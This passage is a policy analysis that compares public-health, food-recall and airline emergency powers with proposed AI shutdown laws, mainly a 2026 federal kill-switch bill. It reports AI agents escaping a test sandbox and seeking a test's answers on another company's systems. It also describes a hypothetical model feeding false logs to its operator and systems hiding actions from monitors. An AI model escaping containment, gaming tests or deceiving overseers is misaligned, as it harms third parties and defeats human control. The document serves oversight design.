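On 17 May 2026 the WHO Director-General declared an emergency over Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda before convening the committee, which no Director-General had done before (WHO, 2026). Laboratories had confirmed only eight cases in the Congolese province of Ituri and two in Uganda's capital. WHO admitted in *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) that it did not know how many people had the disease. But eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive and clusters of deaths had appeared across Ituri, so the Director-General inferred that the outbreak might be much larger than the figures showed. There was also no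 approved vaccine for this species of the virus.

The committee met two days later and agreed with him. By 17 November the Democratic Republic of the Congo had 11,613 confirmed cases, including 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026). He had judged the epidemic's size correctly from very little evidence. If the rules had required a hundred confirmed cases, he would have had to wait while the virus spread. The declaration did not end the epidemic, which WHO was still struggling to control in November because of fighting in the region.

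The 2024 amendments, in force since September 2025, added a higher level called a "pandemic emergency". A communicable disease has to meet four conditions:

- It is spreading widely in several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is exceeding the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
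- It requires rapid, coordinated international action across whole governments and societies.

All four conditions must hold, whereas two answers are enough for a notification. WHO decided in May and again in August that the Ebola epidemic did not qualify (WHO, *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee*, 2026).

Governments could opt out of the amendments. The United States did so in July 2025, according to ASCP's *US Rejects Amendments To WHO Health Rules Aimed At Improving Preparedness* (2025), and New Vision's *Amended International Health Regulations* reports that eleven countries opted out. Earlier versions of the rules still apply to those countries.

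### January and February 2020

The best-known review of the COVID-19 response is the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021). According to Tandon, a journalist at India's *Tribune*, the panel thought the outbreak in Wuhan had probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January 2020, when the committee first met. The Director-General declared one eight days later.

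Those eight days may have mattered less than the weak response that followed. The panel called February 2020 "a lost month" and asked why the declaration had not spurred more action, according to Health Policy Watch's *Sweeping Report on COVID Pandemic*. UN News' *Independent panel finds critical early failings in COVID-19 response* (2021) describes an earlier interim report in which the panel found that many countries had taken minimal steps. Most governments did not act seriously until their own case numbers rose sharply.

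This is probably partly because WHO can only recommend measures, so no government had to do anything when it declared the emergency. A declaration of an AI emergency could fail in the same way if it contained only advice for developers to be careful. An advance commitment therefore has to attach specific duties to the declaration, such as suspending a model's internal deployment within an hour.

### Food recalls

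The FDA's power over food is the closest of these systems to a handover, because the agency can take a decision away from a private company. Congress granted the power in January 2011. The agency needs a "reasonable probability" that a food is contaminated or mislabelled in certain ways, and that it will cause serious harm or death. It then proceeds as follows, according to the FDA's *Annual Report on the Use of Mandatory Recall Authority*:

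1. The FDA invites the company to stop distributing the food and recall it voluntarily, and sets a deadline.
2. If the company does not comply, the FDA can order it to stop distribution immediately.
3. The company can request an informal hearing, which must take place within two days of the order.
4. After giving the company that chance, the FDA either requires a recall, with a timetable and progress reports, or modifies or cancels the order.

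The agency rarely goes past the first step. It used the power three times in eight years, according to Food Safety News' *Food recalls are a changing mix without being mandatory* (2021), and that count includes cases that ended with the invitation. In the first case, the FDA gave a company called Kasel two business days to say whether it would recall pet treats it had made, and Kasel recalled them, Food Safety Magazine reports. The agency issued its first actual recall order in April 2018, to a seller of kratom, a herbal product, after finding salmonella. It did not use the power in the 2024 fiscal year.

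This could mean that the threat of an order is enough, and Kasel's quick response supports that view. It could also mean that the FDA is too patient. In 2016 the health department's inspector general warned that some voluntary recalls had dragged on for months. Food Safety News' *FDA chasing after voluntary recalls but doesn't often take mandatory route* (2018) reports that the inspector general later listed six failings in the FDA's oversight of recalls, and that the agency had since sped up changes. Both readings are probably partly right. An invitation to recall a product voluntarily works well when it comes with a short deadline and the company believes an order will follow.

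A similar procedure would have helped in June 2026, because it is still unclear what the administration asked Anthropic to do before issuing the order. Requiring officials to send a written invitation stating the problem and a deadline would have created a record of their request and given Anthropic a chance to offer something narrower than a complete withdrawal.

An authority following the FDA's procedure would not have to let a model run for two days, which is too long in a loss of control. The FDA's order to stop distribution takes effect before the hearing, and the agency chooses how long a company has to stop voluntarily before it issues the order. An AI authority could give a developer one hour to pause a model, order the pause if the developer refused, and hear objections while the model was off.

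### Emergencies that do not end

The Secretary of Health and Human Services declared a public health emergency over COVID-19 on 31 January 2020. Successive secretaries renewed it, keeping it in force until 11 May 2023. President Biden said in September 2022 that the pandemic was over, and his administration renewed the emergency the following month.

One reason was that other policies had come to depend on the emergency. In 2020 Congress gave states extra money for Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, on condition that they kept people enrolled during the emergency. Ending the emergency would have put millions of people at risk of losing their insurance. In December 2022 Congress separated the enrolment condition from the emergency, which made the emergency easier to end.

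An AI emergency could create the same problem. A regulator that had extra staff or access to a developer's models only during an emergency would have a reason to prolong it, so any oversight that should be permanent needs a legal basis separate from the emergency declaration.

Other emergencies have lasted longer. The Secretary declared one over opioid addiction in October 2017, and the department was still renewing it in 2025. WHO declared one over polio in 2014, and it was also still in force in 2025. Under the regulations, WHO's temporary recommendations expire after three months unless it extends them, and they may not continue beyond the second annual World Health Assembly after the declaration. WHO kept extending the polio recommendations well past that point. The renewals were not necessarily abuses, since both diseases remained serious, but these declarations had become a way of managing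 long-term problems.

Emergency powers can also be kept in place for a new purpose. In March 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, issued an order that let border officials expel migrants quickly to limit the spread of COVID-19. In April 2022 the CDC decided the order was no longer necessary. Several states sued to keep the expulsions going, and a federal judge stopped the CDC from ending them. The order remained in force until May 2023. In a statement on that litigation, Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch warned against "rule by indefinite emergency edict" and criticised officials for issuing such orders and courts for helping to prolong them.

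### The eviction moratorium

Courts limited the CDC's emergency powers most clearly in a dispute over evictions. In September 2020, after a narrower ban by Congress had lapsed, the CDC banned landlords across the country from evicting many tenants who could not pay their rent. It reasoned that people who lost their homes would move into crowded housing or shelters and spread COVID-19.

The CDC issued the moratorium under a different section of the same act, not section 319. That section allows measures necessary to stop disease spreading between states and gives examples such as inspection, fumigation and pest extermination. Congress extended the moratorium once, and the CDC then extended it several more times.

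In June 2021 the Supreme Court left the moratorium in place by five votes to four. Justice Brett Kavanaugh voted with the majority even though he thought the CDC had exceeded its authority, because the moratorium was due to expire in a few weeks and he preferred an orderly end. It lapsed on 31 July. On 3 August the CDC imposed a new one on areas with high transmission, which covered most of the country.

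The court ended the new moratorium on 26 August, by six votes to three, in *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services*. The majority held that the examples in the law showed what kind of measure Congress had in mind, and that it "strains credulity" to find a power over evictions in that law. It also held that Congress must say so clearly if it wants an agency to make decisions of such economic importance. The dissenting judges replied that the law's general wording was broad enough to cover the moratorium, and that the court should not overrule the CDC while infections were rising.

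The Commerce Department took a similar risk in June 2026 when it used export law to control access to Anthropic's models. Courts may well be sceptical when an agency claims a major new power under an old statute. But the CDC's moratorium lasted almost a year before the Supreme Court ended it, so a developer could wait a long time for a judge to correct an overreach.

### How well the limits work

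The record suggests that expiry dates, narrow lists of powers and separate advisers each do less to limit emergency powers than they seem to on paper, though defenders of those powers argue that such safeguards can contain them.

An expiry date forces an official to make a decision and defend it in public, but it does little more if the same official can renew the measure on the same facts. It can even protect a doubtful measure, as it did in June 2021, when Justice Kavanaugh voted to leave the CDC's eviction moratorium in place partly because it would expire within weeks. Requiring an independent reviewer to approve extensions would help, but the rule would also have to cover new orders based on the same facts. Otherwise an AI authority could let one order lapse and issue another three days later, as the CDC did.

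Narrow lists of emergency powers seem to work better than general grants of power. Declarations under Section 319 have lasted for years without much harm, because the powers ASPR lists mostly concern money and paperwork. The eviction moratorium rested on a general power with examples attached, and the CDC interpreted the general part broadly. A list for AI emergencies should therefore be exhaustive. If it names suspending external deployment, suspending internal deployment and securing the weights, the authority should not also be allowed to take "other necessary measures".

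Advisers with no vote cannot stop a determined official, as the mpox decision showed. But they make a bad decision easier to spot, because the public can compare it with their advice. Their approval also makes a good decision more credible, as it did after the Ebola declaration.

### The five questions applied to health emergencies

| | US declaration | WHO declaration | Food recall |
|---|---|---|---|
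| What triggers it? | The Secretary's judgement | The Director-General's judgement, often after a notification under Annex 2 | A reasonable probability of serious harm from a faulty product |
| Who decides? | The Secretary | The Director-General, with advice from a committee | The FDA |
| What does the other side cede? | Very little, since the powers are mostly funds and waivers | Nothing, since WHO only makes recommendations | The decision to keep selling the food |
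| How does anyone check compliance? | The Secretary reports emergency spending to Congress | Governments report to WHO, which can ask questions | Companies report progress, and officials check whether the food is still on sale |
| How does control return? | The declaration lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary renews it | The Director-General ends the emergency, and recommendations lapse after three months unless extended | The FDA cancels the order or the company completes the recall |

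Inspectors can check compliance with a recall more easily than with an AI shutdown, because they can walk into a shop and look for the product.

### Judgement compared with numbers

Judgement works better than a numerical threshold when a danger is new or moving fast, because an official can combine weak signals that no single threshold would capture. The Ebola declaration is the best example, and the closure of Silicon Valley Bank is another. Judgement is also harder for a company to evade than a fixed threshold, which the company can stay just below.

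Judgement works less well when the official has reasons to wait. In January 2020, no threshold required the Director-General to declare an emergency. A threshold based on case counts might not have helped much, though, because it would have depended on the figures China reported. Judgement is also harder to challenge, as Anthropic found in June.

Annex 2 is a useful compromise between judgement and fixed rules. Officials use their judgement to answer fixed questions, and a fixed number of positive answers creates a duty to notify. An outsider can later examine each answer. Time limits, such as the 24 hours for a notification and the two days for a food recall hearing, are also easy to state as numbers, even when the danger is hard to measure.

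Officials can also use numbers to decide when an emergency is over, if they understand the danger well enough. Kenya and Nigeria both had cases in the 2026 Ebola epidemic, and by November each had begun a 42-day countdown to declaring its outbreak over. Forty-two days is twice the longest time the virus normally takes to cause symptoms, so hidden transmission is unlikely after that long without a new case. Nobody knows an equivalent period for an AI system that has escaped its developer's control. A hidden copy could stay inactive for months and then start running again, so a quiet period alone would be weak evidence that the emergency had ended.

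## How airlines contract to supply aircraft in a crisis

Airlines in the US Civil Reserve Air Fleet have agreed in advance to help in an emergency, whereas banks and food companies must obey emergency orders whether or not they agreed to. Each airline signs a contract promising to fly for the military when it runs short of transport aircraft, and in return gets preference for the Pentagon's peacetime business. The aircraft serve ordinary customers until the military calls them up, which it has done three times since the fleet began in 1951.

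One large difference from AI is that an airline promises to do more of its ordinary business, whereas an AI developer would promise to stop its own.

### Who can call up the fleet

*The Civil Reserve Air Fleet and Operation Desert Shield/Desert Storm* (Chenoweth, 1993), a RAND study, traces the fleet to the start of the Korean War, when the military lost time arranging contracts with airlines. The fleet's contracts set the price and terms in advance.

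The fleet's legal basis is the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth considered using against Anthropic. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Afghanistan Evacuation* (2021), the fleet operates under the president's power to control the distribution of goods and services for national defence. The Transportation Department manages the airlines' membership. The commander of US Transportation Command, which moves troops and supplies, can activate the fleet with the defence secretary's approval. Before 1992, a commander could call up the first group of aircraft without that approval.

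Chenoweth explains that an airline outside the fleet could still be called into emergency service, because the Transportation Department could use its aircraft to keep vital parts of the economy working. Joining at least gave an airline a say in the terms of its service. AI developers have had a similar reason to negotiate since June 2026, when the Commerce Secretary showed that he could restrict a model without its developer's agreement.

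The fleet has three stages, which Air Mobility Command's *Civil Reserve Air Fleet*, a fact sheet from the Air Force command that runs it, describes as follows:

- Stage I is for minor regional crises and disaster relief.
- Stage II is for a major war in one region.
- Stage III is for national mobilisation.

Airlines have 24 to 72 hours to get aircraft and crews ready, depending on the stage. In July 1990, Stage I had 38 aircraft, Stages I and II together had 187, and all three had 506. Stage I took only a few aircraft from each airline so that none lost much of its market. Stage III would have seriously disrupted airline schedules. The military can activate part of a stage, and it considers activation only when volunteers cannot provide enough aircraft.

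### What airlines receive and what they keep

The military reserves much of its peacetime air transport for member airlines instead of paying them a fee for being ready. Members that pledge more useful aircraft get a larger share. This business averaged about $508 million a year between 1986 and 1992, excluding the Gulf War, according to GAO's *Military Airlift* (1992). Air Mobility Command told GAO that it would have bought these flights anyway, so the incentive may have cost the government little.

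The military also pays airlines for the missions they fly, at rates agreed in advance. It paid them about $1.5 billion during the Gulf War. Air Force officials estimated that buying enough aircraft to do the same work would have cost $15 billion to $50 billion.

To join the international part of the fleet, an airline had to commit 40% of its suitable aircraft and keep four crews for each, the Congressional Research Service reported in 2021. Military inspectors examine the airline's aircraft, training and maintenance before it gets a contract, and the Pentagon reviews its safety and finances every six months.

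During an activation, the military decides what each aircraft will carry, where and when. The airline still owns the aircraft, supplies the crew, fuel and maintenance, and controls how the crew carries out the flight. It can refuse a mission because of operational risk, but otherwise the arrangement is close to obedience on the scale from notification to full control.

### The three activations

The military activated Stage I on 17 August 1990, about two weeks after Iraq invaded Kuwait. Many airlines provided more aircraft than their contracts required. GAO found that some wanted the extra business, while others hoped to avoid a Stage II activation.

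When officials asked airlines late that year about activating Stage II, the airlines wanted to wait until after Christmas, their busiest season for cargo. Officials activated it on 17 January 1991, minutes after the air campaign began. Some of the people Chenoweth interviewed thought lobbying had helped delay the activation, but Air Mobility Command said it had not needed the extra cargo aircraft until January. An AI developer could similarly press an authority to wait until after a product launch, and outsiders might never learn whether the pressure had worked.

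By 2003 Stage I had grown to 78 aircraft (Government Executive, *Defense taps commercial aircraft for Middle East deployments*, 2003). The Pentagon called up the 47 passenger aircraft for the buildup to the Iraq war and left the 31 cargo aircraft on call (Gilmore, *DOD activates commercial airlift reserves*, 2003). It ended the call-up once volunteers could meet the need (U.S. Air Force, *Reserve air fleet call-up ending*, 2003).

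| | Gulf War | Iraq war | Afghanistan evacuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 17 August 1990 to 24 May 1991 | 8 February to 18 June 2003 | 22 August to 13 September 2021 |
| Stage | Stage I, then part of Stage II | Part of Stage I | Part of Stage I |
| Aircraft activated | 38 at first (GAO counts 41), 56 from January and more in March | 47 | 18 |
| Contribution | With volunteers, about 64% of passengers and 25% of air cargo | Moved troops to the region | Over 25,000 evacuees |

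*The DoD's Use of the Civil Reserve Air Fleet* (DoD Inspector General, 2022) reviewed the third activation. On 20 August 2021 officials warned 11 airlines that the military might need them, and all 11 replied within 18 hours. Two days later the military activated aircraft from six airlines, and each said within an hour that it could do the job. Air Mobility Command then released one of the six, Hawaiian Airlines, because it had no operations set up in the European region, so an airline's quick promise was weak evidence that it could do the job.

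Airlines with experience of military flights adapted more easily than others. The military trained airline representatives every year and held an activation exercise with each airline every two years. But the military had expected to move American troops, not foreign civilians, and several representatives asked for training on evacuations.

The worst problems were between government agencies. The State Department had hired its own aircraft, and some tried to land at crowded bases where controllers were not expecting them. Officials also lacked reliable passenger lists and wrote some by hand. The flights became easier to coordinate after Transportation Command placed staff in the other agencies.

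### Lost customers and unpaid costs

GAO found that before 1990 many airlines had benefited from the peacetime business without expecting an activation. Afterwards, many told GAO they might pledge fewer aircraft unless the terms changed.

The airlines' main complaint was lost customers. Some customers had moved to foreign airlines or to competitors outside the fleet, and two cargo airlines said former customers had been forced to sign long-term contracts with foreign carriers. The airlines couldn't measure these losses, because a recession had hurt the whole industry at the same time. The government refused to pay for lost market share.

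The airlines also claimed $99.1 million for extra expenses such as delays and hazard pay. By September 1992 the government had paid $18.7 million to settle claims worth $26.3 million, and the rest were outstanding. Airlines complained that the military called up aircraft and then left them idle, earning nothing.

Insurance was a more immediate problem. Chenoweth reports that commercial insurers cancelled many airlines' policies when the activation began. Government insurance didn't cover flights within the United States, even as part of a military mission. Airlines that volunteered had the least certain cover, because one government programme began only on the day of activation. Some airlines therefore offered fewer aircraft in the first weeks.

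The military and Congress changed several of these terms. A 1992 law extended government insurance to the domestic part of a mission. New contracts guaranteed payment for eight hours' use a day, for up to 30 days, even if the aircraft sat on the ground. According to Ferrero's *Study shapes future of commercial airlift augmentation*, after a later 18-month review the military raised the guarantee to 12 hours a day and promised that a Stage I activation would last at least a week, with a week's notice before it ended. The military also reduced the number of aircraft each airline had to put in Stage I to one.

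Most airlines kept their commitments to the fleet, which shrank from 506 aircraft in 1990 to 476 in July 1993. By 1996 airlines had pledged 114 of the 120 large cargo aircraft the military wanted and more passenger aircraft than it needed, according to GAO's second *Military Airlift* report. A voluntary commitment can evidently survive an expensive first use if the authority is willing to renegotiate afterwards.

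### What an AI commitment could borrow

The government could pay AI developers to stay ready, provided they pass inspections. To be ready, a developer would need an up-to-date record of every copy of its model weights, staff on call and a tested way to shut down each model.

It should spread such payments over time. In the 1980s the Air Force spent about $600 million strengthening passenger aircraft to carry military cargo, mostly on Pan American's planes. The airline went bankrupt in 1991, and 13 of its strengthened aircraft went to leasing companies and left the fleet. An AI developer's commitment could similarly lapse if the company collapsed and sold its weights, unless the commitment required any buyer to accept the same terms.

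The stages are also worth copying. An authority could start with one model or one type of use, and go further only if that was not enough. Calling for volunteers first would also help, if there was time.

Rehearsals would need to include every agency that might give orders. In an AI emergency, the Commerce Department, Homeland Security and the Pentagon could all contact the same developer, just as different agencies sent aircraft to the same bases in 2021. A drill with only the developer and one regulator would not reveal this problem.

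This division of control would also suit AI: the authority would give orders and the developer's engineers would carry them out. But a developer should not have an airline's right to refuse. An airline that declines a dangerous mission keeps the aircraft on the ground, which is usually safe, whereas a developer that declined to stop a dangerous model would leave it running. The developer could have a right to propose a safer way to stop the model, as long as the deadline still applied.

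### What a developer could receive in return

An activated airline loses some customers but earns money from every mission. A developer that stopped its best model would lose that model's revenue and still have to pay for its computers and staff. It could also lose market share, a loss the government refused to cover for airlines in 1991. Any offer to developers would therefore have to be worth more, relative to the business at risk, than the one airlines accept.

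Government contracts are the most obvious incentive to offer developers. Agencies already buy AI services and could prefer developers that have made a commitment. However, the contracts might be too small to matter much. Airlines' peacetime government business came to about half a billion dollars a year for the whole fleet, a tiny amount compared with the estimated value of Anthropic's computing agreements. But airlines joined even though Chenoweth describes military business as only a marginal influence on which aircraft they bought.

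Such contracts can also lose value when the government most needs the airlines' commitment. After the Cold War the military expected to buy fewer flights in peacetime, even as it brought troops home and became more dependent on airlift in a crisis. In 2007 the Pentagon proposed guaranteeing airlines more business at the start of each year, and the Congressional Budget Office (2007) reviewed the proposal for Congress.

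Contracts would also give officials leverage over developers on other matters, as Anthropic found in its dispute with the Pentagon. To prevent this, the agreement could say that a developer loses its preference only if it breaks the emergency commitment. This term would protect developers only if a court would enforce it.

Liability protection seems a better fit, because stopping a model can expose its developer to customers' claims for lost service. The government could cover those claims when the developer obeys an order to stop. The Gulf War experience suggests that cover should begin as soon as the developer stops at the authority's request, even before a formal order. Otherwise a cautious developer would have a reason to keep the model running until the order arrived. The government should not cover damage the model has done, since that would weaken the developer's incentive to prevent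 an emergency.

Extra computing power from the government would appeal to AI developers, which spend heavily on it. The military considered offering member airlines a comparable benefit, the use of its airfields when civilian airports were full. Extra computing power would be of limited use to a developer during a stop, when many of its own machines might be idle, but it could help the company catch up afterwards. It could also help the company build a more dangerous model sooner. The government could reduce that risk by limiting the computers to safety research and testing, though this would make the offer less attractive.

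### The risk of dependence

A serious objection to paying with contracts is that the government may come to depend on the companies it is supposed to control. In 1991 the full fleet would have provided 93% of the Air Force's long-range passenger capacity. Because the military needed the airlines, they could press for better terms, and over the years they got many of the changes they wanted. Ferrero reports that the military's own aircraft had become more flexible, which gave it another reason to ask less of the airlines.

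Suppliers can also come to depend on the government. Air Mobility Command did not let an airline pledge its whole fleet, partly so that no airline would rely too heavily on government business. The government could similarly limit how much of its AI work it gives to any one developer, and keep a second supplier ready to take over essential services.

The danger is greater with AI. When the military activates the air fleet, it wants the aircraft to fly, both as the buyer and as the authority in charge. But an agency that relied on an AI model would want to keep it running, even if the authority had good reason to stop it. The agency that buys a developer's services should therefore not decide whether to shut down the developer's models.

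## Bills and laws that would let a government order an AI shutdown

A legislature could give officials the power to stop an AI model whether or not its developer had agreed to a handover. Such a law would remove two of the main weaknesses of a voluntary commitment, because the developer could not withdraw and its competitors would also have to obey.

Congress has not passed a law that would let the government order an AI shutdown. The most detailed American proposal is the AI Kill Switch Act, which two House members introduced in July 2026. They cited the Hugging Face break-in as a reason to pass it, but the bill's wording might not cover that incident. California's governor has recommended a similar power for the state. The European Commission can already have a model taken off the EU market, and Chinese regulators can suspend AI services under general rules.

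### Which companies and models the federal bill covers

On 23 July the Democrat Ted Lieu of California and the Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas brought the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) before the U.S. House of Representatives as H.R. 9917. It would apply to a company that meets all of these conditions:

- It operates a large AI system or a product built on one.
- It offers the system to others, for example as a hosted service.
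- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

A system counts as large if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, would update these definitions every year.

The revenue condition spares small firms, but it could also exempt a firm whose model causes an emergency. Colgan and colleagues imagine a mid-sized firm that licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented machines. The adapted model then breaks into the computer systems of hospitals and utilities while giving the firm false logs. Such a firm might well earn too little for the bill to apply. The bill would probably cover the original developer, but in this scenario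 the developer controls neither the adapted model nor the machines, so an order to the developer would not stop the model.

It is also unclear whether the bill covers models that a developer keeps for its own use. All the conditions refer to the same technology, so a company could argue that it has duties only for models it sells. Officials could answer that OpenAI qualifies through its commercial products, so they can give it orders about any large system it runs. The main model in the Hugging Face break-in was a research prototype with no customers, so a court might have had to settle this question first.

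### What a developer would have to be able to do

Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, Homeland Security would have to require each company to maintain the technical ability to do four things:

1. Stop inference.
2. End users' access to the system.
3. Suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary considers risky.
4. Shut the system down.

The Secretary must also consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a system, disabling one of its capabilities or moving services that depend on it to an earlier version. These would be an improvement on export law, which let officials restrict only who used Fable 5.

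The listed actions cover inference and access but not training. A developer could switch off a dangerous model for its customers and staff while still training its successor. Because the Secretary's orders "may include" the listed actions, the Secretary could arguably order a pause in training too. But a judge might disagree, just as the Supreme Court refused to read a general power over disease as allowing a ban on evictions. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI voluntarily stopped both training and inference for the prototype, which is more than the bill clearly allows an official to order.

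### The four kinds of covered incident

The Secretary could give an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. The table shows how the four definitions apply to the Hugging Face break-in, ignoring that exclusion.

| Covered incident | Did the break-in qualify? |
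|---|---|
| Sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut a system down | Probably not, because nobody had yet ordered the agents to stop |
| Unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage | No, because the damage was modest |
| Concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | Unclear, because OpenAI could have missed the activity without the agents hiding it |
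| A loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend | Probably yes, because the agents hunted for a test's answers on another company's systems |

The last definition is much broader than the others. The bill gives examples, such as a system that changes its safety restrictions without permission or gains unauthorised access to its own model weights, but sets no minimum level of harm. A coding agent that ignored its instructions and loosened one of its own restrictions could meet the definition. An official who wanted a reason to intervene could probably find one among the 44 incidents that METR documented. The main limit on the Secretary would then be the requirement that the response be proportionate.

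The definitions are also too narrow, because they apply only after an incident has happened. If government testers found a dangerous capability in an unreleased model, the Secretary could not order the developer to hold the model back.

On the public facts, even if the bill had been law, the Commerce Secretary would still have needed export law to act in the June dispute over Anthropic's models. Researchers had only found a way around the safeguards on Fable 5. The model had not pursued a goal of its own or resisted a shutdown, and nobody had reported mass harm. This undermines one of the sponsors' main claims. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, they presented the bill as a response to both that dispute and the Hugging Face break-in, and said it would deal with models that have "insufficient guardrails".

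### Whether an escape from a test would count

OpenAI's agents broke out during a cybersecurity test and kept working on the test task, so whether the bill applied could depend on its exclusion for testing. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* quotes OpenAI's statement that the "incident occurred during an internal evaluation". A company could rely on that description to try to avoid an order.

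The counterargument starts from the bill's definition of red-teaming, which requires "a controlled environment". OpenAI no longer controlled the environment once its agents had reached the internet, and Hugging Face had never agreed to take part. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so a lawyer could argue that a badly contained test is still a structured one.

A court would probably decide that the break-in counted, since the sponsors named it as a reason for the bill and the opposite reading would exempt some of the most serious incidents so far. But the sponsors may not have had it in mind when they wrote the exclusion, because the draft on Lieu's website is time-stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. They could remove the doubt by adding a sentence saying that testing ends when a system reaches a computer whose owner has not consented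 to the test. A developer could already put the same sentence in its own commitment.

Even with clearer wording, the bill would have done little before 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack. The bill also gives a developer 15 days after learning of a covered incident to report it. If the sandbox takeover that OpenAI discovered on 5 July had counted as one, the report would have been due on 20 July, a week after the break-in ended.

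Other rules require faster reporting of some incidents. California's existing law on frontier AI, Senate Bill 53, also allows 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, but only 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers that sign the code of practice for the EU's AI Act agree to send a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach.

### From the order to the courts

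If the bill became law, an emergency order would work as follows:

1. The Secretary consults the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence and determines that a covered incident has occurred. Neither of them has a veto.
2. The Secretary orders the company to take action proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident.
3. "As soon as practicable", the company preserves the model weights and the records of what the system did, warns users and operators, and confirms that it has carried out the order.
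4. Homeland Security verifies this, for example through an audit or an inspection on site. The Secretary also sends Congress a report, for which the bill sets no deadline.
5. The company has 48 hours from the order to petition the Secretary to reconsider. The petition does not suspend the order, and if the Secretary has not answered within five days, it fails.
6. The company can ask the D.C. Circuit to review the order if it files within 60 days.

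Keeping the order in force during a petition makes sense, but the petition goes to the official who gave the order, and that official can reject it by doing nothing. The court is more independent but has no deadline, so an AI company could wait months for a ruling, whereas a judge has 24 hours under Title II. The court that would hear the company's case also upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic.

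The bill's largest omission is any provision for ending an order. An order has no expiry date, and the Secretary does not have to renew it or state what the developer must do to have it lifted. By contrast, even a public health emergency declaration lapses after 90 days unless the health secretary renews it. A developer under this bill could have to negotiate its way out of an order, as Anthropic did in June.

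Violating the emergency provisions would carry a civil penalty of up to $20 million a day. For other violations, such as failing to maintain a shutdown capability, the maximum is $2 million a day. Homeland Security would have to give notice and an opportunity for a hearing before imposing either penalty. A company that defied an order for 18 days, the length of the June restrictions, could owe $360 million. That would hurt a business near the $500 million threshold but might not deter one with computing agreements worth hundreds of billions. The Attorney General could also ask a court to intervene, which would probably matter more to a large developer than the fine.

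Another clause weakens the penalties by excusing a violation that results from a "technical defect" if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. The clause is reasonable for a faulty reporting system. But it seems to apply to the whole bill, so a developer whose shutdown mechanism failed in an emergency might escape a fine by repairing it three weeks later. Regular tests of the mechanism would be a better safeguard than the fine, but the bill does not explicitly require them.

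Lieu's office said in August that he wanted Congress to pass the bill in 2026. It was still a proposal on 12 November, when *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) listed it with a Senate bill and a bill from Representative Tom Kean. If both chambers do not pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### California's recommendations

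California has moved faster, though its plan is less detailed than the federal bill. Governor Gavin Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on 18 September. He gave the state's Government Operations Agency until 16 November to advise on several changes to the law, including a "kill switch" for frontier models. An independent organisation would continually check that the switch worked.

The agency consulted the state's emergency services office and four outside experts. Newsom published the result on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the agency recommends that the state:

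- set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, with independent testing throughout training, development and deployment
- require companies to report more kinds of safety incident
- require each company to have a verified protocol for shutting down its models
- have the authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency
- have the power to cap recursive self-improvement, which the Governor's office describes as a model designing "its own successor without human input"

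The state legislature would have to turn these recommendations into law and settle what counts as an emergency, which official gives the order and how soon a court must review it. The federal bill shows how court review can go wrong. A deadline of a few days for the first ruling, with the model off in the meantime, would protect the public without leaving a developer to wait for months. Newsom leaves office in January, but his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

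The cap would address the development of new models, which the federal bill barely addresses, but it would be hard to define. If the legal test were "without human input", a developer could avoid the cap by having an engineer approve each AI-generated design. Anthropic, which has far better information about its models than a legislature does, has rewritten its own threshold for automated AI research twice in 2026.

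Independent checks will also take time, as the agency has until 1 May 2027 to publish the criteria for the organisations that would do them. If the state gained its shutdown power sooner, it would at first have to rely on companies' own assurances that their switches worked.

California has unusual influence over the AI industry because 32 of the world's 50 leading private AI companies are based there, by Governor Newsom's count. A shutdown order to a developer there could affect users everywhere. But the state's power may not last, because the federal government's stated goal is a national framework that overrides state AI laws, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes. Newsom has asked the federal government to adopt California's approach or at least treat it as a minimum.

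### The European Commission's power to recall a model

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Although this is worded as a request, a provider that does not comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026.

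The Commission can act before an accident happens. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to a model that poses a serious risk. Depending on what it finds, it can ask the provider to add safeguards or withdraw the model. A bypass like the one in Fable 5 could in principle lead the Commission to use these powers, but it would not be a covered incident under the American bill.

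The procedure is better suited to a developer that refuses to fix a known problem than to a model that is currently attacking other companies. The Act sets no emergency timetable for Article 93. The Commission's power is also limited to the EU market, so a provider could comply by withdrawing from that market and keep running the model elsewhere. And the Act generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, which would exclude most of OpenAI's work on its prototype. The Act does cover testing in real-world conditions, but OpenAI had not planned to run its test on the open internet.

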